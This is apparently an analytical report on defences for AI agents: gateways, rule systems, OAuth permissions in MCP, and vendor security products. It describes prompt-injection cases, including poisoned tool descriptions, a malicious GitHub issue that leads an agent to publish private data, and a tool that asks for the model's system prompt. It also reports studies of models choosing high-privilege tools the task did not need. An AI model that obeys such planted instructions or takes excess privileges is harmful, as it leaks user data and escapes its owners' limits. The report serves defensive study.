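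ClawGuard enforces its rules with ordinary code, but a language model writes the task rules and judges whether skills are safe. A weak model does both jobs badly. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent lost 21.6% of its usefulness when the user gave no approvals, compared with 8.1% with GPT-5.4. The model must also write the rules before it reads anything malicious. A poisoned tool description can arrive before the first call, so ClawGuard has to keep tool descriptions out of the model's context while it writes the rules.

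### Results for AgentGuardian and ActGuard

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from an agent's normal behaviour. The researchers tested it on two applications, a research assistant that emails reports and an IT support agent. For each, they recorded 60 harmless runs and extracted the usual order of tool calls, the usual inputs, and limits such as running time and hours of operation. AgentGuardian then treated anything outside those patterns as a violation.

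AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 attempts to mislead the agents, which leaves an attack success rate of 10%. The test was so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The researchers gave no success rate for the same attempts without AgentGuardian, so the improvement is unknown. AgentGuardian also wrongly rejected eight of 80 harmless runs and flagged another six in which the model had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. The researchers reasonably did not count those six as false alarms, but a user would have had 14 of the 80 runs interrupted.

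ActGuard allows more flexibility. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it will need next. If it then chooses a different tool, ActGuard looks for the passage in earlier tool results that caused the change. It also traces the arguments of each call, such as a web address, back to the text they came from. A second language model examines the suspicious passages. ActGuard hides any that this model judges malicious, and the agent then tries again. The final decision still depends on a model's judgement of text, but the model has much better evidence than a prompt filter does.

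Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared ActGuard with other defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks in which an agent often has to change its plans. The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 51.1% | 53.5 |
| Protect AI classifier | 0.9% | 1.4% | 101.0 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 212.2 |
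| DRIFT | 19.1% | 3.6% | 236.8 |
| ActGuard | 47.5% | 2.1% | 105.7 |

ActGuard almost eliminated successful attacks and let the agent complete more of its tasks, but each task took about twice as long. Much of its success came from checking tool-call arguments. When the researchers removed that check, the attack success rate on one part of the benchmark rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. A list of approved tools would not stop an attacker who changes only the recipient or the address, and attackers can often do this without changing which tool the agent uses.

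The researchers also tried to defeat ActGuard by repeating the malicious text many times and by adding an instruction telling the second model to call it harmless. Neither attack raised the success rate, though heavy repetition caused some tasks to fail. They did not report a test in which an attacker kept rewriting the text after each failure, the method that raised the success rate against Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer.

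### Trusted plans and untrusted data

CaMeL, a more radical design that Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues described in 2025, uses two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data, but can't change the plan. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from and can restrict where it goes.

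In the GitHub example, the plan might be to fetch the open issues and summarise them. The malicious issue would reach only the model that writes the summary. It could make the summary misleading, but it couldn't add a step that opens a private repository, even if nobody recognised the attack.

The drawback is that the agent has to plan before it reads the data. If the user tells it to fix whatever the issues describe, it can't list the necessary steps until it has read those issues. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that plans made at the start of AgentDyn tasks rarely matched the steps the agent needed. This helps explain why CaMeL completed none of the tasks under attack in their comparison. Its attack success rate of 0% on that benchmark is weak evidence of security, because an agent that completes no tasks is also hard to misuse. The test came from the developers of a competing system and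 used tasks poorly suited to CaMeL, which should do better on routine work with predictable steps.

It is unclear whether any security company sells CaMeL or a product with the same design. An MCP gateway could not provide that design on its own, because it receives a call only after the model has chosen it. The company that builds the agent would have to separate planning from reading.

### The work of writing rules

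Before a gateway can enforce limits on an agent, someone has to know what the agent should be allowed to do. Abaev and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent whose rules would have to list every possible destination. More general patterns save work but are easy to get wrong.

Invariant's introductory email rule has such a mistake. It accepts any recipient matching `.*@company.com`. According to the same documentation, the test works like Python's `re.match`, which doesn't require the pattern to reach the end of the address. An email to `thief@company.com.example.net` would pass as internal. Other examples in the documentation avoid the problem with a symbol that marks the end of the address.

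Rules that software writes need checking too. *AgentGuardian* includes a sample rule meant to limit an agent to text files in two folders. As printed, the pattern's third alternative accepts any name without spaces, so the rule would also allow text files in other folders. The same rule lets the agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, so an employee who worked late would trigger a violation. More data helps with some of these problems. A pattern based on ten recorded runs accepted any text, while one based on 60 was much narrower.

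Companies also have to maintain their rules. Invariant's GitHub rule applies to a list of named tools, so it would miss a new tool that someone forgot to add. A list of permitted tools is safer because it blocks a new tool until someone approves it, but it creates more work and more complaints.

### Human approval

When a rule can't determine whether a call is safe, a gateway can hold it for a person to approve or reject. Vendors sometimes add this step after a security problem. SecurityWeek reports that Docker Desktop 4.50.0 fixed a flaw that could leak users' data, in part by making Docker's AI assistant, Ask Gordon, request confirmation before running any MCP tool.

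Approval works badly if people have to give it often. Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day, and its gateway holds 1,000 of them for approval, including all five attacks. The other 995 held calls are safe. People who learn that nearly every held call is safe will start to approve calls without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Most of Anthropic's paid testers did not refuse even a clearly dangerous command.

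ClawGuard's attack tests automatically refused every approval request. A real user would approve some of the malicious calls, so the attack success rate would probably be higher in practice. Task-specific rules can reduce the number of requests. Requests are also more useful if they show the call's full arguments and which rule was in doubt.

### The gateway as a target

A gateway is valuable to an attacker because it holds the credentials for many servers and may be able to start programs. In Docker's GitHub demonstration, the gateway had access to the Docker socket, the channel used to control Docker. It needed this access to start servers in containers, but anyone who took over the gateway could have used the socket to take over the computer.

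In June 2026, Docker fixed a serious flaw in its gateway, CVE-2026-55887. Container images can carry text labels, which normally describe their contents. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50746 · Go · Github.Com/Docker/Mcp-Gateway* (2026) explains that the gateway treated one of these labels as part of its own settings. An attacker who made a malicious image could therefore choose which of the user's folders the container could open and which account it ran under. By choosing the whole file system and the administrator account, the attacker could take control of the computer.

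The container offered no protection because the attacker had set its limits. One of Docker's safeguards prevents a program from gaining extra privileges after it starts, but this program started with them. With Docker's fix, the gateway takes only descriptive information from the label.

According to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), the attack required the user to refer to a malicious image, and a researcher reported the flaw to Docker on 20 May. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) rates the severity as high and lists every version from 0.21.0 up to, but not including, 0.42.2 as affected. None of the three advisories mentions an actual attack.

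An earlier flaw in Docker's gateway let a malicious website control the tools behind it. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Docker/Mcp-Gateway package* says the flaw affected two connection modes, including the streaming mode Docker used in its GitHub demonstration. The gateway now supports an access token to prevent this.

Another gateway, agentgateway, had a flaw, CVE-2026-29791, in the component that turns tool calls into ordinary web requests. An argument could alter other parts of the request, such as its address or headers, so the service could receive a request that the tool's schema didn't allow. Version 0.12.0 fixed the flaw, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

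The foundation also describes a problem that is harder to fix. Gateways often limit how much of a request they read, because reading very large ones takes memory and time. If a request exceeds the limit, a rule may check only the first part, and an attacker could put the harmful part after it. The gateway therefore has to signal to the rule that the text is incomplete, and the company has to choose between blocking some large but harmless requests and letting unchecked text through.

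## Limiting an agent's identity, permissions and credentials

A gateway can stop a harmful call only if one of its rules covers that call. A company can also give the agent credentials that don't permit the call, so that the service receiving it refuses. The company assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the agent, and limits what the attacker gains. This follows least privilege, a principle much older than language models, under which a program gets only the access its task needs.

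### One request and its token

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise this week's invoices, which are in her mailbox. The agent's host connects to a remote MCP server for email. MCP handles permission with OAuth, a standard that lets one application use an account on another without learning the password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The host sends the mail server a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with directions to its authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The reply should also list the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as `mail:read`.
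2. The host opens the authorisation server's page in the employee's browser. She logs in and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server returns a one-time code through the browser, and the host exchanges it for an access token. The host must also present a secret that it created before step 2, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
4. The host attaches the token to every later request, and the mail server checks it each time.

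The table shows what the mail server can check. The protocol recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't specify how long they should last, so the 15 minutes here is only an example.

| Question | Answer in this example | What the mail server does |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access is it? | The employee's | Opens only her mailbox |
| Which service is the token for? | This mail server | Rejects tokens meant for other services |
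| What does it allow? | `mail:read` | Refuses a call that sends email |
| How long does it last? | 15 minutes | Rejects the token after that |

If the agent tries to send an email, the server should return an error that lists the missing scope. The host can then ask the employee to grant it. She may notice that a summary shouldn't require sending anything, or she may approve without reading. The new request should also include the scopes the host already had, so permissions build up. The flow has no step that removes them when the task ends.

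None of these checks depends on why the agent made a call. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it hardly helps against prompt injection, because the agent holds a valid token while it reads the malicious email. The host may also have a refresh token, which is more valuable to a thief because it can be exchanged for new access tokens without asking the user again.

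The harm an attacker can do through an agent also depends on whose access the agent has. In Microsoft 365, according to *Lost in Permissions* (2026), a delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user and open only what that user can open. An application permission needs no signed-in user and may cover mailboxes across the whole organisation. An attacker who fools an agent could therefore get everyone's email if the agent has an application permission, but only one employee's if it has a delegated permission.

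### Confused deputies

An agent that uses its user's token to follow a stranger's instructions is a confused deputy. An MCP server can be one too. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on a server that connects many applications to another company's service, such as an online calendar. The MCP server uses one fixed ID with that service, whichever application is connecting.

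1. The user approves the MCP server's access to her calendar, and the calendar service stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
2. The attacker registers an application with the MCP server and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a new authorisation request, and she clicks on it.
4. The calendar service finds the cookie and skips its approval page.
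5. The MCP server sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can use the calendar as the user.

No language model is involved, so a prompt filter has nothing to check. The remedy is for the MCP server to show its own approval page for each new application before contacting the calendar service.

MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service or forwards the token it received. A server that needs access to the calendar must get a separate token for it. Otherwise a token stolen from one service could work at several others, and the calendar's logs might record the wrong party as the source of a request.

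An MCP server can also fail to distinguish between its callers. After being authorised once, it stores that authorisation and uses it to serve any program that connects. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. They analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers, ran some of them to confirm the results, and found missing, cached or reused authorisation in 2,846 (46.4%).

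That share overstates the immediate danger. Some of these servers may run only on one person's computer, where MCP doesn't call for OAuth. In a separate check of 87 popular open-source MCP projects, the researchers found that eight had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

### MCP's authorisation rules, 2024 to 2026

The first version of MCP required no authentication for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes up to November 2025, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) covers the current version.

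| Version | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Adopts OAuth 2.1 for remote servers, including the secret that protects one-time codes |
| June 2025 | Servers publish which authorisation server they use and accept only tokens meant for them |
| November 2025 | Applications can identify themselves with a web address that describes them, which becomes the preferred method |
| July 2026 | Hosts check who issued an authorisation response and keep each authorisation server's credentials separate; automatic registration of new applications is deprecated |

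In an example from the March 2025 rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the MCP server issued its own tokens. The June change made it easier for a company to use its existing login system instead.

The issuer check introduced in July 2026 addresses mix-up attacks. A host may deal with many authorisation servers, one of which may belong to an attacker. Suppose the user connects to the attacker's MCP server. The attacker's authorisation server redirects her browser to the legitimate one that protects her mailbox, and she approves what looks like a normal request. The legitimate server returns a code, but the host sends it to the attacker's server, which it has on record for this login. The attacker can exchange the code for a token. The secret from step 3 doesn't help, because the host sends that to the attacker as well.

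Under the new rule, the host records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. If the response contains an issuer value (`iss`), the host must compare the two and stop if they differ. But including the value is only a recommendation for authorisation servers. If an honest server omits it and has never advertised support for it, the host continues without the check. The project expects to require the value in a later version.

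### What the protocol leaves to the host and the company

Authorisation is still optional in MCP. Local servers that exchange messages directly with the host are supposed to take their credentials from the computer's settings instead of using OAuth, so companies have to protect those settings themselves.

Each server's developer also decides how finely to divide permissions into scopes. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the host should ask for every scope on the server's published list. A long list therefore produces a token with broad permissions, and *Security Best Practices* calls publishing every possible scope a common mistake.

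Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists four other things the specification does not cover: the agent's identity, authorisation of each request, delegation and audit. Tigera sells security software, so it benefits from pointing out gaps, but its list is consistent with the rules above. A token can identify the employee and the application without showing which of the company's agents made the call, or whether the employee or a malicious email prompted it.

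### An email assistant with two different tokens

The invoice assistant could have full access to the mailbox, or read-only access to the invoice folder and no permission to send email. The table compares the two, assuming the agent has no other tools except where noted.

| Attack | Full mailbox access | Read-only access to one folder |
|---|---|---|
| An email tells the agent to forward contracts to a stranger | Succeeds if the model obeys | Fails, because the agent can't open the contracts or send email |
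| An email tells the agent to delete messages | Succeeds if the model obeys | Fails |
| A thief steals the token | The thief can read, send and delete until it expires | The thief can read one folder until it expires |
| The mail server's code secretly copies email (tool trojan) | Exposes the whole mailbox | Exposes one folder, if the server's own access has the same limit |
| A fake invoice contains the attacker's bank details | The summary may repeat them | The summary may repeat them |
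| A poisoned description tells the agent to read an SSH key with another tool | No protection | No protection |

The narrow token stops the first two attacks however the attacker words them. It also reduces the damage from the next two, but does nothing about false information or the agent's access through other tools.

The restriction makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer reply to suppliers. An agent that has to send email needs permission to do so, and would still have been exposed to `postmark-mcp`, which added a recipient to emails the user wanted to send. The assistant could write drafts for the employee to send, but Google's permission for managing Gmail drafts also allows sending.

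Gmail's permissions can't limit an agent to one folder, so a company that wants this limit has to put another program between the agent and the mailbox. *OAuthHub* (2026) describes a research system that does this. It runs locally, filters the data an application receives and restricts what the application can do. The researchers examined 218 applications and found only six that needed open-ended access the system couldn't support. This result comes from analysing what the applications do, not from testing the system against attackers.

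### Moving data between two permitted systems

Suppose the company also lets the narrow assistant post summaries in a Slack channel that includes outside suppliers. A malicious invoice contains instructions to copy every supplier's prices into the channel. The mail server receives a valid token for reading the folder, and Slack receives a valid token for posting. Each service correctly allows the request it receives, but has no information about the other request.

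SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* describes gaps like this, which remain even when every token is valid. Making either token expire sooner wouldn't help. The company needs either a rule in the host or gateway that tracks data from one system to the other, or separate agents for the two jobs, with no way for the first to pass the prices to the second.

The number of combinations grows quickly as a company adds servers. A study summarised in *MCP Poses Security Risks* estimated a 36% chance of an exploitable configuration with two MCP servers, 52% with three and about 92% with ten. These figures depend on which servers the researchers sampled and what they counted as exploitable, but they show why approving servers one at a time can miss dangers that come from combining them.

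### Choosing the smallest permission

Least privilege assumes that someone can identify the smallest sufficient set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this assumption on the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. One set is smaller than another if the other allows all the same operations and at least one more. Sometimes a task has no single smallest sufficient set, because two sets both work, nothing smaller than either does, and each allows operations the other doesn't.

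An agent can read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations in 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the company is more worried about damage or about leaks.

Xu found no single smallest permission for about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the rates may differ for real agents' work. This is a problem for any product that promises to calculate a single minimum automatically. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the request.

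Even the narrowest scope can be too broad for a task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that scopes cover a kind of operation, not its details. A scope can allow payments but can't limit them to "a quarter of my bank balance", because that amount depends on information from another service. The paper proposes permissions tied to the user's actual request, which the services involved would enforce together.

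A company also can't rely on the agent to choose a less powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job, but the low-privilege ones sometimes returned temporary errors. The researchers counted how often a model used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

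Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 48 others after one or two low-privilege tools had failed. An attacker who can cause such failures might therefore push an agent towards its most powerful tools. Withholding those tools prevents this, regardless of which tools the model tends to choose.

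Agent skills can also lead an agent to do more than the user asked. *SkillScope* (2026) tried 16,743 user tasks with published skills and confirmed that 7,033 (42%) involved excessive actions, such as collecting or sending data the task didn't require. Most of these actions came from the skills' written instructions rather than their code. Narrow permissions would block some of them even when the skill's author meant no harm.

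### Exposed servers and leaked keys

Zhou and colleagues used Shodan and FOFA, search engines for internet-connected devices, to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They contacted each one and confirmed that 7,973 were live.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could access more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

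The researchers also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common kind, present in 96.6% of these servers, involved automatic registration of new applications. But the researchers had selected servers that offered this feature, so the result doesn't apply to all 2,428. It still supports MCP's decision in July 2026 to phase the feature out.

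Fixed keys often leak from the settings files where users store them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub pages. GitGuardian, which sells software to find such leaks, confirmed that 2,117 were valid. Google API keys and PostgreSQL database passwords were the most common of these. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to put keys directly into the file.

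An earlier survey suggests that fixed credentials were widespread from the start. In 2025 Astrix examined more than 5,200 public code repositories for MCP servers and found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. OAuth was more common among the servers Zhou and colleagues studied, but those were live remote servers and Astrix studied published code, so the difference doesn't prove progress.

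### Products for agents' accounts and keys

Companies that already managed employees' logins sell many of the products that address these problems. One of them, Okta, made Okta for AI Agents generally available on 30 April 2026. It keeps an inventory of a company's agents and replaces fixed keys with short-lived tokens. According to Okta, it looks for unregistered agents by watching company-managed browsers for employees granting access through OAuth. This method would miss an agent that uses a key copied into a settings file. The product covers connections between people and agents but not between agents, according to its support pages (Okta, 2026).

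In August Okta added Agent SSO, which uses an OAuth extension called Cross App Access. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) explains that the extension moves the decision about access from the individual employee to the organisation, so an employee can no longer connect an agent to a forbidden application this way. MCP has adopted Cross App Access as an optional extension, according to SecurityBrief. Both sides of a connection have to support it. SiliconANGLE's *Okta expands Cross App Access ecosystem to secure AI agent connections* (2026) reports that more than 25 software makers had signed up by June, including Anthropic, Slack and Atlassian.

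Other products keep the real credentials out of the agent's settings. The security company Tuskira offers a free gateway that stores them in encrypted form (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI Agent Gateway*). The agent has only a key for the gateway, which adds the real credential to each call that the agent's profile allows. Kong, which makes gateways for ordinary software, launched a similar product, Token Vault, in November (Mitchell, 2026, *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access*).

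Such a gateway would greatly reduce leaks like those GitGuardian counted. It does less against prompt injection, because a manipulated agent can still use the gateway to make any call its profile allows. Also, if a Tuskira customer doesn't tie a gateway key to one profile, anyone who steals the key can choose any profile.

Rubrik, known for backup software, sells a product that grants temporary permissions for individual tool calls, according to a press release on ITWeb, *Rubrik unveils Agent Identity to secure agentic actions in real-time* (2026). This could prevent agents from accumulating scopes, which MCP's own authorization flow allows. The product still needs a rule for deciding which calls to permit.

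Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) listed 16 products in this category on 17 November. They include Auth0's service for agents, Aembit's service for programs that log in to other programs, and a product from BeyondTrust, which became known for controlling administrators' accounts. None of these three companies started with a prompt filter, nor did Okta, Kong or Rubrik. SailPoint, which bought Entro, also came from identity management. Cisco and Check Point bought this technology separately from their prompt filters.

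## Which products added new defences and which renamed old ones

Most companies that sell identity products for agents never sold a prompt filter, so they had none to rename. The companies that could have rebranded one are those that did sell filters, and the larger firms that bought those companies. Strictly, a rebrand is the same classifier sold under an agent label, with no new data and no new ability to block.

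Five questions help to tell a rebrand from a new defence:

- What data does the product receive? A filter that receives only the user's prompts can't detect a poisoned tool description.
- What makes the decision: a classifier, a fixed rule or a permission? Rewording an attack may defeat a classifier, but not a list of permitted tools.
- Can the product stop an action before it happens? An alert after the agent has sent an email comes too late.
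- Did the function exist before 2025?
- Has anyone outside the company tested it? A new function can still work badly.

The table gives the answers as of early December 2026, mostly from the vendors' own documentation. "Not established" means public documents don't provide enough information to determine the answer. The evidence on F5 is the most limited because it comes mainly from a short entry in the Agent Security Index, which checks its listings against vendors' websites.

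| Product | Data it receives | What makes the decision | Can it stop an action first? | Did it exist before 2025? | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point AI Guardrails (Lakera) | Prompts, answers, tool descriptions, calls and results | Classifiers, a check of calls against the user's request, a list of tools | Yes, if the customer's software waits for the verdict | Prompt filter yes, tool-call checks no | Li and colleagues, mostly on prompts |
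| SentinelOne (Prompt Security) | MCP calls and results, servers' source code | Risk scores, rules, prompt-injection detection | Yes | Prompt filter yes, MCP gateway no | None known |
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS (with Protect AI) | Tool descriptions, arguments and results | Detectors for injections, private data, web addresses and other risks | Yes, if the customer scans the call before running it | Protect AI's filters yes, MCP scanning no | None known for MCP scanning |
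| F5 AI Guardrails (CalypsoAI) | Prompts, answers and agents' actions; details not established | Filters and written policies; not established for tool calls | Not established | Prompt filter yes, agent functions not established | SecureIQLab, on hostile inputs |
| CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian (Pangea) | Tool descriptions, arguments and results, activity on the computer | Classifiers, rules about which agents may run | Yes | Prompt scanning not established, agent functions no | None known |
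| Cisco AI Defense, through MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions and, for some scans, source code | Pattern rules, a language model, Cisco's own analysis | A scan can warn before use; blocking of running calls not established | Prompt filter yes, MCP Scanner no | King and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues, on the scanner |
| Lasso MCP Gateway | Requests to MCP servers and their responses | Filters and access rules | Yes | No, released in April 2025 | None known |

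Anthropic released MCP in late November 2024, so the MCP functions in the table almost certainly date from after 2024, though they could still use older classifiers.

Six of the products in the table receive data that a plain prompt filter did not, and none of the six is entirely a rebrand. The remaining product, F5's, is hard to judge from its short listing. However, a vendor can avoid the definition of a rebrand just by connecting its old classifier to tool results and letting it block them. Whether a product makes a new kind of decision is a more informative test.

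Cisco added a new kind of check, which compares a tool's code with its description, although outsiders do not appear to have tested it. Lasso's latest addition is a faster filter, a guardrail engine called LEAP that it announced in September 2026. By Lasso's own measurements, LEAP takes less than five milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. That speed is useful when a filter has to check every tool result, but it doesn't show how many attacks the filter catches.

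### Check Point's comparison of tool calls with the user's request

Lakera's documentation shows how its prompt filter gained new functions. The *API Reference* describes an apparently older library for protecting "LLMs and agents" built with LangChain, a popular framework. By default, the library sent text to Lakera's prompt-injection classifier. If Lakera had added nothing else, its agent product would have been a renamed prompt filter.

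On 30 July 2025, Lakera added a label for text that comes from a tool (Lakera, *Container version*, 2025). Check Point announced seven weeks later that it was buying the company. Lakera extended the service to agents' tool calls in a release note dated 3 December (Lakera, *Container version*, 2025). Most of Lakera's release notes from this period concern retrained classifiers, fewer false positives and dashboard changes.

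The larger change came on 1 June 2026. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) introduced a detector for tool calls that don't fit the user's request, and a list that lets customers allow or forbid particular tools. Check Point also began offering an inventory of a company's agents, with a risk rating for each.

The detector's apparent successor, Dangerous Deviation, is still in beta. According to Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense*, it flags a tool call only if the action is dangerous and no message from the user or developer justifies it. An action is dangerous if it leaks sensitive data, widens someone's access or destroys lasting resources. Instructions in a tool's result never count as justification.

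Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* gives an example. A customer asks a shop's AI agent about an order, and the agent prepares to send customer records to an outside email address. The Dangerous Deviation check flags the tool call because nobody asked for it. A separate check finds a bank account number and a social security number in the call's arguments. A call to load a new colour theme for the shop would have passed because, though irrelevant, it is harmless.

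This decision requires the user's request, the proposed call and the origin of every message, so a filter that scores each text separately can't make it. In Invariant's GitHub demonstration, the user asked the agent to look at open issues and the agent published private data, so both conditions seem to hold. The detector could in principle have stopped that leak without recognising that the issue was malicious, but it could not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, whose code added the extra recipient after the model had made its call.

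Dangerous Deviation still relies on a judgement that can be wrong. An attacker may make a harmful step look like part of the user's task, and a user who tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document may get false alarms. Lakera has set the detector to avoid false alarms, even though this means missing some marginal cases, and advises customers to observe it on their own traffic before letting it block anything. The list of allowed tools is simpler and allows or blocks a tool regardless of what the call contains.

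Lakera's service only returns a verdict on whether something is wrong, and the customer's software has to act on it. In Bifrost, a gateway that supports the service, the gateway controls when the check runs and whether to block (Bifrost's *Check Point's AI Agent Security*). Protection therefore depends on how the customer connects the service. The documentation for LiteLLM, another gateway, lists MCP tool calls as outside the coverage it has verified for Lakera.

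Lakera's advice to customers is also inconsistent. Its instructions for agents recommend checking every step, before each tool call runs. A more general Lakera guide recommends checking the whole interaction once, after the model responds. That works for a chatbot, but an agent may have made a harmful tool call by then.

Lakera scans tool descriptions with only the prompt-attack classifier, which can flag a harmless tool because of its wording. The customer can then exempt that tool from scanning. The exemption ends if the tool's description changes, but not if its parameters change. An attacker who controlled an exempted tool could therefore add instructions to a parameter's description without the classifier scanning them.

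### CrowdStrike's familiar detectors in a new place

CrowdStrike's first product for agents stayed closer to the filter the company had bought. CRN's *CrowdStrike Debuts AI Detection And Response* reports that CrowdStrike launched AI Detection and Response (AIDR) in 2025, based on Pangea's technology. TrueFoundry, whose gateway can connect to AIDR, describes it as "the evolution of the Pangea AI Guard product" and asks Pangea's users to switch.

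AIDR includes a proxy for MCP servers. According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic Collectors*, the customer puts the proxy's start-up command in front of the server's own. The proxy then starts the server and sends the server's tool descriptions, the agent's arguments and the tools' results to CrowdStrike for checking. Customers can write separate rules for each of these three. But CrowdStrike's examples use two detectors that were already typical of prompt filters, one for malicious prompts and one for confidential and personal data.

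In the first example, a tool counts the letter R in "strawberry", but its description also contains an instruction to pass the model's full system prompt as an extra argument. When the customer sets the malicious-prompt detector to block, the agent receives an empty tool list and can't use the tool. The proxy is more than a rebrand because it receives new data and can block in a new place, but it still relies on an old method, a classifier that flags text resembling an attack. The proxy also has to start the server to get its tool list, so harmful start-up code would run before any check.

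The second example shows a problem with moving a filter from chat to tool calls. Masking that would hide a number from the reader in a chat can change the result of a tool call. A personnel tool returns employees who have broken company rules, and can search for one by social security number. If the customer masks these numbers in arguments, the tool searches for a masked number and finds nobody, so an agent could wrongly conclude that an employee has a clean record.

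On 1 September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian as the successor to AIDR. Guardian links an agent's prompts, tool calls and MCP servers to later activity on the same computer, such as file and network access. Customers can also decide which types of agent may run. CrowdStrike had sold software for monitoring computers long before it bought Pangea, so the new part is the connection between two older kinds of product.

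That connection could reveal a tool trojan that copies a user's files, which no prompt filter can detect. How well it works is unknown. When King and colleagues tried ordinary monitoring rules on agents, the rules raised alarms in every session, so Guardian would need rules that suit agents' normal behaviour. CrowdStrike announced an AI gateway at the same time, but it was still in pre-beta.

*CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian Secures Autonomous AI Agents* (Smith, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's chief product officer, AJ Shipley, as saying that Pangea had delivered "human-initiated prompt-level protection", whereas agents "don't type, they act". A year earlier, when it announced the purchase of Pangea, CrowdStrike had promised guardrails against the misuse of agents and unauthorised tool calls.

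Shipley was promoting a new product and had a reason to make the old one, CrowdStrike's Falcon AIDR, sound limited. AIDR already did more than check what people typed. For example, in July 2026 it gained a feature for stopping risky tool calls by agents built in Microsoft Copilot Studio, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026).

### A reused scan and a relaunched gateway

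Palo Alto Networks presents its MCP protection as an addition to its existing scanning service. Its *Detect MCP Threats* explains that Prisma AIRS accepts tool descriptions, arguments and results through this service and checks them for prompt injection, toxic language, private data, dangerous web addresses and several other risks.

In the company's worked example, an agent requests a file from the design service Figma, but the request's argument contains a script that downloads and runs a program. Prisma AIRS classifies the call as malicious because of a web address in the script. It also finds a credit card number in the tool's result. The detectors for prompt injection, malicious code and threats to agents find nothing, although the customer may not have switched them all on. The two detections came from checking web addresses and searching for private data, both long-established methods.

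The scan in this example includes the tool's result, so the tool had already run. To stop a call, the customer has to submit its arguments for scanning before the tool runs. An unofficial connector for the code editor Cursor does this and can block the call. When the connector finds problems in results, it only records them, according to cdot65's *Release Notes*. Its default settings also shorten or skip long texts, which could leave a malicious instruction unscanned.

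One part of Prisma AIRS does fit the strict definition of a rebrand. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding the Prisma AIRS MCP Server* describes a text scan that the agent has to call as an MCP tool. In the sample workflow, the agent submits the user's prompt and later its own answer, the same data a chatbot filter received in 2024. The scan cannot block anything itself, so a successful prompt injection could make the model skip the call or ignore the verdict.

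The scan in the Figma example examines a single call, but Palo Alto Networks warns in *From API to MCP Gateway* that a sequence of calls can leak data even when each one looks harmless. Portkey's gateway, which Palo Alto Networks bought in 2026, handles whole streams of traffic and would be a better place to look for such sequences.

On 28 May 2025, ten weeks before SentinelOne announced that it would buy Prompt Security, the company's *Security for Agentic AI* (2025) introduced a new defence, an MCP gateway that ran on employees' computers. The gateway could find unapproved servers, record their traffic, block risky tools and remove malicious arguments. Prompt Security also examined servers' source code and gave each server a risk score. These functions require data that a prompt filter doesn't have, and some of the decisions don't depend on the wording of a prompt.

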